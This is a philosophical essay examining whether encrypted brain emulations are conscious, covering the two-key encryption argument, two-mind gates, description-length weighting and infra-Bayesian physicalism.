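Wegloop and Vach work through a circuit of ten gates with the keys 3 and 5. Its nine input numbers decrypt to 001110101 under 3 and 010110010 under 5. The output, −1,223,600,000, decrypts to 1 under 3 and 0 under 5, which are the circuit's correct answers for the two inputs. They also prove that any two primes work as keys, so an engineer can hide any two files of the same length in one ciphertext.

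### How the contradiction arises

Imagine a person in a room with a screen and loudspeakers, which play a file, and a camera and microphone, which record the person's response. A program simulates the person's behaviour if it produces the same recording from the same file. It may be a brain emulation, but it doesn't have to be. The argument then goes like this:

1. If a program behaves just as a person would, running it produces the experience that the person would have, and no other.
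2. The experience that a run produces depends only on the program and its input, and not on how anyone made that input.
3. One file shows somebody asking "What is your name?" and another shows a cat playing with yarn. A person would have very different experiences of the two.
4. One ciphertext decrypts to the question under the first key and to the cat under the second, and the encrypted program is the same for both keys.
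5. Someone who encrypts the question, runs the program and decrypts the result with the first key gets the person's response to the question. So the run produces the experience of being asked.
6. Someone who encrypts the cat film as the same ciphertext and uses the second key gets the person's response to the cat. So the run produces the experience of watching the cat.
7. These are the same program and the same input, so the run has each of two different experiences as its only experience, which is impossible.

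Wegloop and Vach assume that decrypting a result can't change what happened during the run. They give up the first premise because giving up the second would make experience depend on a ciphertext's history.

They allow that a simulation might be conscious, although their title says that consciousness cannot be simulated. They claim only that the simulation's experience would not generally resemble the person's. A physical replica of the person might have the same experience, because it would repeat the physical processes and not just the behaviour.

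### Two calculations carried in one

The two readings never interfere because of the Chinese remainder theorem. For two different primes, each possible pair of remainders is left by exactly one whole number between 0 and one less than the primes' product. Adding or multiplying these numbers adds or multiplies the two remainders separately. Arithmetic on the numbers therefore carries out two independent calculations, one for each key.

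A practical difficulty makes this plainer. Multiplying two numbers roughly adds their lengths, so if a program squared 5253 and then kept squaring the result, it would have a number of about 4 billion digits after 30 rounds. An engineer can prevent this by dividing every result by 10,403, which is 101 × 103, and keeping the remainder. This doesn't affect either reading. After each gate, a memory cell then holds one of just four numbers:

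- 0, which reads as 0 under both keys
- 1, which reads as 1 under both keys
- 5253, which reads as 1 under 101 and 0 under 103
- 5151, which reads as 0 under 101 and 1 under 103

A cell with four possible states stores two bits. The machine keeps two bits in every cell and applies each gate to both. An engineer can change one bit without changing the other. Suppose the cells describe a woman in a dentist's chair under the key 101, and the same woman swimming under the key 103. One of the bits read under 101 records whether the dentist has numbed her tooth. Adding 5253 to that bit's cell turns it from 0 to 1 and leaves the swimmer's bit in the same cell unchanged.

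A functionalist can therefore say that the machine runs two minds. They may be two copies of one person with different experiences, or two different people if the program is a general one that takes the description of a brain as part of its input. Wegloop and Vach come close to describing this. They point out that the encrypted program could feed its results back into itself and so hold two video calls at once, with as many runs as the ordinary program would normally need for one call. Adding the second caller requires four states per cell instead of two. A third key would allow a third caller, but each cell would then need eight states.

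The same contradiction arises without encryption. Suppose an ordinary computer has two separate memories and runs the program on the question in one and on the cat film in the other. Someone who looks only at the first memory's output sees the response to the question, and the first premise implies that the run experiences being asked the question and nothing else. By the same reasoning, someone who looks only at the second memory's output would conclude that the run experiences only the cat film. People would respond by accepting that a run can have more than one experience and dropping the words "and no other" from the premise, rather than by denying that a computer can simulate two people at once. I think this is the right response to the two keys as well.

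Someone also has to put the second reading into the ciphertext, because it would almost never get there by chance. If an engineer encrypts a file of 1,000 bits under the key 101 and picks each q at random, each number has roughly a 1 in 103 chance of decrypting to the right bit of the cat film under the key 103. The chance that all of them do is about 1 in 10²⁰¹³.

### Every experience that a computation can be read as having

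Wegloop and Vach consider a version of this solution in which a computation produces every experience it can be interpreted as simulating. The run then produces both the experience of being asked a question and that of watching a cat, so there is no contradiction. They reject this solution because they think it would attribute experiences to ordinary physical processes on an enormous scale.

Their example is a box of sand that someone is shaking. Many yes-or-no facts describe the sand, such as one binary digit of a particular grain's position. We can choose a set of these facts that, read in a fixed order, at first spell out the file with the question, and wait until they spell out the person's response. If there are enough facts to choose from, some set will do this almost at once. The sand has then gone from the question to the response, and can be interpreted as simulating the person.

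Suppose the files are 100 bits long, half of them ones, and there are 200 facts, half of them true at the start. About 10⁵⁸ selections of 100 facts begin with the right number of ones and zeros, and there are only about 10³⁰ possible responses, so after enough shaking some selection almost certainly gives the right response. Wegloop and Vach add that the sand follows deterministic laws, so its behavior is a real computation rather than a series of accidents. By the same reasoning, a computer running one simulation would also be having countless other experiences, and nobody could use it to produce a particular one.

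This is the same problem as Putnam's rock, and the same answers apply. Whoever picks the grains has to know the response beforehand. Naming one of 10⁵⁸ selections takes about 193 bits, which is more than enough to encode the whole 100-bit response. If the file had shown a cat instead, the same grains would have produced nonsense. By contrast, the keys 101 and 103 are each only seven binary digits long, and they work for every input.

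*A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* estimates how rarely an object passes a test that covers other inputs and states. A computation with 1,000 parts, each with ten possible values, has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ overall states, and a physical system that runs it must go from each of them to the right next state. Chalmers puts the chance that an arbitrary set of physical states meets this requirement at less than one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ multiplied by itself 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times.

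One can therefore limit the proposal to interpretations that work for all inputs and rely on the machine to do the computing. This version includes the interpretations given by both keys but excludes those of the sand. Wegloop and Vach's argument fails because they wrongly claim that any version broad enough to remove the contradiction would also attribute experience to many common processes.

They mention two other loopholes. One is that logic may not apply to experience, which would make the contradiction harmless. But then, they say, nobody would know whether to simulate a mind by running a program or by peeling an orange. The other is that every physical process may produce every possible experience, a view they call "Hyper-Panpsychism". A simulation would then have the right experience, but it would also have every other experience, and so would everything else. Neither loophole helps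 someone who wants to know what a particular emulation feels.

Stoica (2023), in *Does a computer think if no one is around to see it?*, reaches a similar result without encryption. He argues that if a computer has a mind, it has many, which are unaware of one another and have contradictory thoughts. His main premise is that a machine's internal structure is irrelevant to what it computes, since universal computers with very different structures can simulate one another. He also argues that human minds don't have this ambiguity, and infers that they aren't computations. The premise about structure is reasonable in computer science, where people care about getting the right result, but Chalmers doesn't accept it for minds, because two machines can get the same result through different patterns of cause and effect.

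### Whether a secure scheme could hold two minds

Wegloop and Vach say their scheme is not necessarily secure. In fact, Euclid's algorithm easily finds the keys, because there is no noise to hide them.

The noise that makes the integer scheme secure doesn't rule out a second reading. Someone who knows two keys, p₁ and p₂, can look for a number that satisfies

c = m₁ + 2r₁ + p₁q₁ = m₂ + 2r₂ + p₂q₂

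where m₁ and m₂ are the two bits, and r₁ and r₂ are small. If the keys have no common factor, the Chinese remainder theorem guarantees that there is one. Both readings then survive addition and multiplication until the noise gets too large.

An emulation has to run much longer than that, so the machine needs bootstrapping, which refreshes the ciphertexts using an evaluation key. The numbers in that key are normally close to multiples of one secret key and look random under any other. In the toy example, adding 1010, a multiple of 101, to 5253 gives 6263. This still decrypts to 1 under the key 101, but dividing it by 103 leaves a remainder of 83, which isn't a bit. The first refresh would therefore turn the swimmer into noise, while the woman in the dentist's chair would carry on.

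To keep both minds, an engineer would also have to make the evaluation key decrypt in two ways, so that each number in it encrypts part of p₁ under p₁ and part of p₂ under p₂. This seems possible in the integer scheme, but only for someone who chose both keys and intended to run both brains. In practice, a second mind could not arise by accident.

CKKS offers a simpler way to put two minds into one ciphertext. It packs many numbers into each ciphertext, so an engineer could use half of the slots for the toothache and half for the swim. The hardware would still perform a single series of operations on shared ciphertexts, but this hardly seems paradoxical, because decrypting the result with one key would reveal two brains side by side.

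### Gates that run two programs

Wegloop and Vach leave aside the view that the inner pattern of cause and effect is what matters. The philosopher Oron Shagrir raises the problem for that view in *Computation, implementation, cognition* (2012). He imagines an electronic gate with two inputs. Its output is above 5 volts if both inputs are, below 2.5 volts if either input is, and in between otherwise. The gate is an "and" gate whether 1 means "above 5 volts" or "above 2.5 volts". But when both inputs and the output are at 3 volts, the gate is calculating that 0 and 0 make 0 on the first reading, and that 1 and 1 make 1 on the second.

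Shagrir suggests that a machine built from gates like this could run one mind's program in two different states. If the program is enough for experience, the machine would have one mind that sees a red ball and another that sees a blue one, and neither would know about the other. Three voltage ranges are too few for this, because a "not" gate given 3 volts would have to output more than 5 volts on one reading and less than 2.5 volts on the other at once. A fourth range solves the problem. The integer machine likewise has four numbers, and Shagrir allows for gates with more levels.

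Chalmers had already accepted, in a passage that Shagrir quotes, that one piece of matter can have more than one mind. His example is a powerful computer running two AI programs. Shagrir thinks this makes computational functionalism less plausible, partly because the additional minds would be deluded and would have no effect on anything. For example, if one reading controls a robot's arm, the mind on the other reading may decide to wave and wrongly believe that it has.

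This is possible, but it isn't unique to shared hardware. Any emulation whose output never reaches the outside world is in the same position, though if it has a simulated body in a simulated room, its simulated arm still moves. In the two video calls, each caller has a key and a screen, so neither is cut off.

Shagrir's *Can a brain possess two minds* (2012) also argues that such cases undermine the assumption that the mental supervenes on the physical. One physical state does go with two different minds here, but supervenience requires only that any exact copy of the machine would have the same two minds, and it would. Taylor's function h is also compatible with such cases, because it maps each physical state to a state of all the minds in the universe together.

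Someone who rejects the idea of two minds in one machine could say that only the most detailed description of the machine counts. The integer machine would then be running a program with four-state cells, not either woman's brain. Shagrir considers such a rule and calls it ad hoc, because it implies that a person would have no mind if some of her neurons turned out to have three stable states instead of two. He also considers counting only the program that interacts with the outside world, but both programs do so in the video-call case.

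The two-key example therefore does little to weaken the view that consciousness depends on inner structure. Supporters of that view already reject the first premise, because a giant lookup table behaves like a person and, on their view, may experience nothing. Wegloop and Vach say that similar behaviour is the only reason they could think of to expect a simulation to be conscious. The neuron-replacement argument gives a different reason, based on the brain's organisation, and Wegloop and Vach say that their own argument doesn't bear on it.

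The number of minds does matter for how people treat the machine. Wegloop and Vach suggest that simulating a suffering person and simulating a happy one might be ethically equivalent, since neither simulation would have the experience it appears to have. They add that their argument may contain mistakes, and that it might sometimes be best to act as if simulations felt what they appear to feel. If the machine does have two minds, an operator who holds only key 103 sees a woman enjoying a swim and has no reason to intervene, while the other woman's tooth hurts in the same memory cells. Switching off the machine would end both the toothache and the swim. An operator who knew about both women could relieve the toothache by adding 5253 to the right cell.

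## Formal rules for finding minds in a physical world

A rule that could find minds without depending on anyone's key would take a complete physical description of the two-key machine and return a list of the minds running in it, with a number for how much each one counts. Taylor's function h, which maps physical states to mental ones, would be part of such a rule, but she doesn't say how h works.

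Computationalists, who think that minds are computations, have two uses for the rule. The first is moral, to work out whether running a suffering emulation three times produces one instance of suffering or three. The second is to test theories about the world. Physics describes fields and particles from nobody's point of view, but a person's evidence is what they see and hear. In Daniel Filan's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy, who researches the theory of AI alignment, gives the example that quantum field theory does not directly predict what she will see if she turns her head two degrees. To get a prediction, she first has to find herself in the physical description.

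Chalmers's conditions test whether a given system runs a given program, but they don't assign weights. Two other, more ambitious rules partly do this, and they give different results for the encrypted emulation.

### Weighing minds by description length

Suppose someone feeds random bits to a general-purpose computer and lets it treat them as a program. The chance that the bits spell out one particular program of L bits is 2^−L, because each bit has to come out right. The weight of an output x is the total chance of all the programs that produce it:

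m(x) = sum of 2^−length(p) over every program p that outputs x

The shortest program usually contributes the most, so the weight is roughly 2^−K, where K is the length of that program in bits. Mathematicians call this weighting the universal distribution.

*Summary of UDASSA*, by the programmer Hal Finney, applies the weighting to "observer-moments", which are stretches of experience too short to contain any noticeable change. Finney proposes that you treat your present observer-moment as a random draw from all of them, with those of greater weight more likely to be drawn. UDASSA stands for "universal distribution" plus "absolute self-selection assumption", and the second term refers to this random draw. Finney suspects that most of the weight of observers like us comes from programs with one part that generates a universe and another that picks out the observer. Such a program can be much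 shorter than one that lists every detail of a brain.

The computer engineer Wei Dai first proposed the theory on an internet mailing list. According to a wiki page titled *UDASSA*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano seems to have reinvented it in 2011. Christiano wrote in *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* that it cleared up some of his confusion about simulations and infinite universes.

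For an encrypted emulation, the part that picks out the observer has to include decryption. If the universe takes u bits, finding the emulation in it takes s bits, the decryption procedure takes d bits and the key takes k bits, then

weight if unencrypted ≈ 2^−(u + s)

weight if encrypted ≈ 2^−(u + s + d + k)

A key of 128 bits therefore divides the weight by 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A participant in the 2014 LessWrong discussion of Aaronson's talk said that a mind under homomorphic encryption is conscious, and that its weight falls exponentially with the size of the key. They did not mention the decryption procedure, which could reduce the weight even more. If the procedure took 200 bits to write down, it would divide the weight by a further factor of about 10⁶⁰.

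Even so, the encrypted woman gets far more weight than a woman whom somebody claims to find in a waterfall. A commenter on Aaronson's 2022 post made this comparison. Decrypting the emulation takes a key and a fairly simple algorithm, but the translation needed to find a person in a waterfall has to contain a description of the whole person. At one bit for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, that description would reduce the weight by a factor of 2 to the power 100 trillion. The waterfall's weight is still above zero, just as, in Tomasik's view, everything fits the concept of consciousness a little.

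It is hard to say what a small weight means for someone in pain. On UDASSA, the weight measures how likely a randomly drawn moment of experience is to be hers. It can't measure how much her toothache hurts, because the encrypted woman goes through the same simulated brain states as the unencrypted one and would describe the pain in the same words. Someone who also used it as a moral weight would have to say that 3.4 × 10³⁸ encrypted toothaches matter no more than one unencrypted toothache. The firm in Taylor's example could then make its workers' suffering count for almost nothing by encrypting them.

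Christiano found an odd consequence for ordinary computers too. Suppose an emulation runs on a computer two atoms thick that could be split into two computers, each one atom thick and running the same emulation. The emulation on the thick computer has two equally short descriptions, one for each layer, so it has twice the weight it would have on a thin one. A reader asked whether someone living on the thick computer should be indifferent between moving to a thin one and flipping a coin to decide whether the emulation ends. Another reader answered that the description might follow the computing system through time instead of listing coordinates, in which case thickness would hardly matter. The weights depend a lot on details like this, which the theory leaves open.

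Description lengths also depend on the choice of general-purpose computer. A reader of *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* pointed out that "description length" has no unique value. Switching to another computer can change every length by up to the size of a program that translates between the two. If that program is 128 bits long, the switch could matter as much as the encryption key.

### Whether the key has to be spelled out

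The factor of 2¹²⁸ assumes that the shortest program lists the key's digits. But the machine's public data already determine the key, so the program could instead contain an instruction to try every number until one fits. The length of this instruction hardly depends on the length of the key. If the instruction took 500 bits, it would reduce the weight by a factor of 2⁵⁰⁰, compared with 2¹⁶³⁸⁴ for writing out the integer scheme's much longer key. The LessWrong participant's claim therefore holds only for short keys, because beyond a certain length, making the key longer hardly reduces the encrypted mind's weight any further.

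The program could also specify where to find a copy of the key. Locating a slip of paper to the nearest millimetre in a room ten metres on each side means choosing among 10¹² places, which takes about 40 bits. If someone has burned the paper, the program can specify a date before the burning, since it generates the whole history of the universe and Finney treats time as another relation among the parts of a pattern. Choosing one day from the past century takes about 16 bits. The program would also need instructions for reading ink on paper, which might take more than 128 bits, so this method helps mainly with long keys. It implies that burning the key reduces the woman's weight by a factor of at most 65,536, although the machine hasn't changed.

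One might object that a search through 2¹²⁸ keys shouldn't be free. The speed prior, to which Taylor appealed, gives less weight to slow explanations. A related measure, which the computer scientist Leonid Levin introduced, adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program:

cost = length + log₂(number of steps)

A search of 2¹²⁸ steps then adds 128 bits to the penalty, as much as writing out a 128-bit key. For the integer scheme, which has a longer key, the penalty would depend on how long the encryption takes to break instead of on the key's length. A version of the LessWrong participant's claim therefore seems defensible after all.

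However, the program has to generate the universe before it can search it. If that takes even one step for each of the universe's 10⁸⁰ or so electrons, another 3.4 × 10³⁸ steps for the search increase the total by less than one part in 10⁴¹, and its logarithm barely changes. The search would matter only if we counted the computation for picking out the observer separately from the computation for generating the universe. I can't see a reason to do that, except to get the answer that encryption matters.

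### Programs that make a difference to physical history

In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel reject adding a separate description of the observer, which they call a bridge rule, to a theory of physics. In the interview with Filan, Kosoy imagines that someone throws a towel over an AI system's camera, turning every pixel black. The AI might consider the hypothesis that the laws of physics change whenever all the camera's pixels are black. That condition is short to describe, so it makes the hypothesis only slightly longer, and an AI that judged hypotheses by length would take it seriously. A physicist would dismiss it because nothing in physics gives one camera a special role.

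Kosoy and Appel also worry about manipulation. A powerful being in another universe could simulate the AI's surroundings and make the simulated AI very easy to pick out. An AI that favoured short bridge rules would then become confident that it was in the simulation, and the being could influence what it did.

In their theory, the agent starts from a hypothesis about the whole world and looks for places where its own program is running. If the program is running somewhere and receiving certain inputs, the agent should expect to observe those inputs. The theory therefore needs a definition of "running", which they base on the agent's joint beliefs about physics and mathematics.

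Suppose a pupil isn't sure whether 7 × 9 is 63 or 64, but knows that her calculator works. She believes it will display 63 if the product is 63, and 64 if the product is 64. Given her beliefs, the product couldn't have been different without the display also being different, so the calculator is running the multiplication. If she leaves the calculator switched off, the display is blank whichever answer is right, so the calculator isn't running the multiplication.

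In general, a program is running if the physical history would have been different had the program's output been different. Kosoy and Appel turn this into a mathematical operation, the bridge transform, which takes the agent's joint beliefs and returns beliefs about which programs are running. The transform also allows for programs that are only partly running. The theory is "infra-Bayesian" because the agent may have a set of probability distributions instead of one, and plans for the worst case among them. This helps an agent that is too small to model its surroundings completely.

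The definition is looser than Chalmers's conditions in that it doesn't require separate physical parts that affect one another as the program's parts do. For example, 63 apples in seven rows of nine would count as a calculation of 7 × 9. A computationalist who cares about inner structure could also ask about smaller programs, such as one that gives the state of a single neuron at a certain step.

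### Kosoy's verdict on Alice

Kosoy applied the theory to Gottesman's Alice, who uploads and encrypts herself to read encrypted emails, in a comment on Aaronson's post in 2022. She thought a rigorous proof should be possible but gave only an informal sketch:

1. Alice experiences something exactly when the universe is running Alice's program with the corresponding input.
2. The universe is running a program exactly when the physical history would have been different had the program's output been different.
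3. What would have been different depends on Alice's own model of physics and mathematics.
4. Without the key, Alice can't predict how the states of the encrypted computer relate to what her program does. In her model, those states are more or less random.
5. So she should not expect to experience anything inside the encryption.

Kosoy allowed for a possible exception if Alice knows the key or has enough computing power in her own mind to find it by brute force.

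The integer scheme shows why the fourth step is plausible. Suppose one bit of Alice's output has the ciphertext 5012. It decrypts to 1 with the key 1001, but to 0 with the key 1253, because dividing 5012 by 1253 leaves no remainder. If Alice can't tell which key is real, then as far as she knows, the memory could contain 5012 whichever bit her program produced, which makes the encrypted computer like the blank calculator.

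But this considers only the computer. A complete physical history also includes an engineer generating the key and writing it down. Suppose the memory contains 5012. If the engineer's notebook contains 1001, Alice's bit is 1, and if it contains 1253, her bit is 0. Alice may not know which history is real, but in each one the physical facts determine her output. So by the definition, her program seems to be running, even if someone later burned the notebook. A proof of Kosoy's verdict would have to explain why the physical history leaves out the notebook. Her sketch is more convincing for Taylor's machine that starts from random data, because nobody ever wrote down a key for it.

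Kosoy faced a similar choice in a second comment, about observers who fall into black holes. She suspected that they also have no experiences. She guessed that the physical history should be defined by what can be observed at the boundary of space, and it is infeasible to work out what happens inside a black hole from those observations. She said a precise analysis would first require adding the relevant physics to her theory.

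The original theory also had trouble representing the belief that a program isn't running. An agent's beliefs had to satisfy a monotonicity requirement, under which it could never rule out that more programs were running than the evidence showed, or even that every program was running. Since the agent plans for the worst case, an agent that wanted to prevent an emulated toothache would find the worst case equally bad whatever it did. In 2025 Marcus Ogren published a revision that removes the requirement. It starts from the possibilities in which as little as possible is running, so an agent can believe that a particular program isn't. Kosoy's verdict can then be stated more firmly, but the argument for it is still a sketch rather than a proof.

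| | Description length | Infra-Bayesian physicalism |
|---|---|---|
| When a mind counts | When a program can pick it out of the world, and more if the program is short | When the physical history depends on what the mind's program does |
| What someone has to choose | A general-purpose computer, and how to count running time | The agent whose beliefs matter, and what the physical history includes |
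| Alice encrypted, without the key | Conscious, but with a very small weight | No experience to expect, according to Kosoy's sketch |
| Effect of burning the key | A limited loss of weight | None, if the physical history includes the time before the fire |

### Experience and expectation

The first step of Kosoy's sketch is about what Alice experiences, while the conclusion is about what she should expect to experience. These can differ when people know different things. If the engineer has the key and Alice doesn't, the engineer's model connects the machine's states with Alice's program and her own model doesn't, so her program is running according to the engineer's model but not according to hers. But if Alice has a toothache, she has it regardless of whose model is used.

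One could insist on using Alice's own beliefs in the definition. Suppose she knows the key and has a toothache while her emulation runs encrypted. If she forgot a few digits of the key, her program would no longer count as running under the definition, so her toothache would disappear even though every simulated neuron carried on as before. Someone could restore her experience by sending an encrypted copy of the key to her simulated screen, but she would have to read the digits before she could experience anything, including reading them. It is much more plausible that forgetting part of the key would make no difference to her toothache.

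But Kosoy has a good reason to bring in somebody's beliefs. The product of 7 and 9 could not have been 64, so it is unclear what "if the output had been different" means for a mathematical fact unless someone is unsure of the answer. The theory needs an agent who is ignorant of some mathematics. For an agent who knew every mathematical result, no other output would be compatible with any physical history, so every program would count as running, even in an empty universe. Relying on an ignorant agent, however, makes the verdict depend on what that agent doesn't know.

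Chalmers avoids this difficulty by asking what would happen if someone changed the machine's physical state, such as the contents of a memory cell. The answer doesn't depend on what anyone knows about mathematics, and for the encrypted machine it is the same before and after the key burns. Kosoy's rule therefore seems to me better for deciding what an agent should plan for than for deciding whether an encrypted woman is in pain.

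Description length doesn't depend on what Alice knows, but it too may be more about expectation than experience. When the LessWrong participant used it to say which minds are conscious, another objected that one shouldn't project one's priors onto the universe. The weights are initially a way to assign probabilities under uncertainty, and showing that they also measure how much experience there is requires a further argument.

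UDASSA doesn't even fully determine what you should expect to experience. Suppose someone copies you, and later copies the copy. The theory gives a weight to each of the three resulting people, but doesn't determine whether you should expect to be the original with probability 1/2 or 1/3. For the same reason, Alice can't use it before she uploads herself to work out whether she will find herself reading the emails.

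Dai himself gave up the theory before developing a different approach, about how to make decisions, as he writes in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*. In *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, he describes looking for a better universal measure, based on the length of a description in set theory, and running into the same problem of which formal language to use. He concluded that without the assumption of a random draw, nobody needs an objective measure of observer-moments. On that view, a number such as 2⁻¹²⁸ could still express how much someone cares about the encrypted woman, but that person would need some other reason to care so little.
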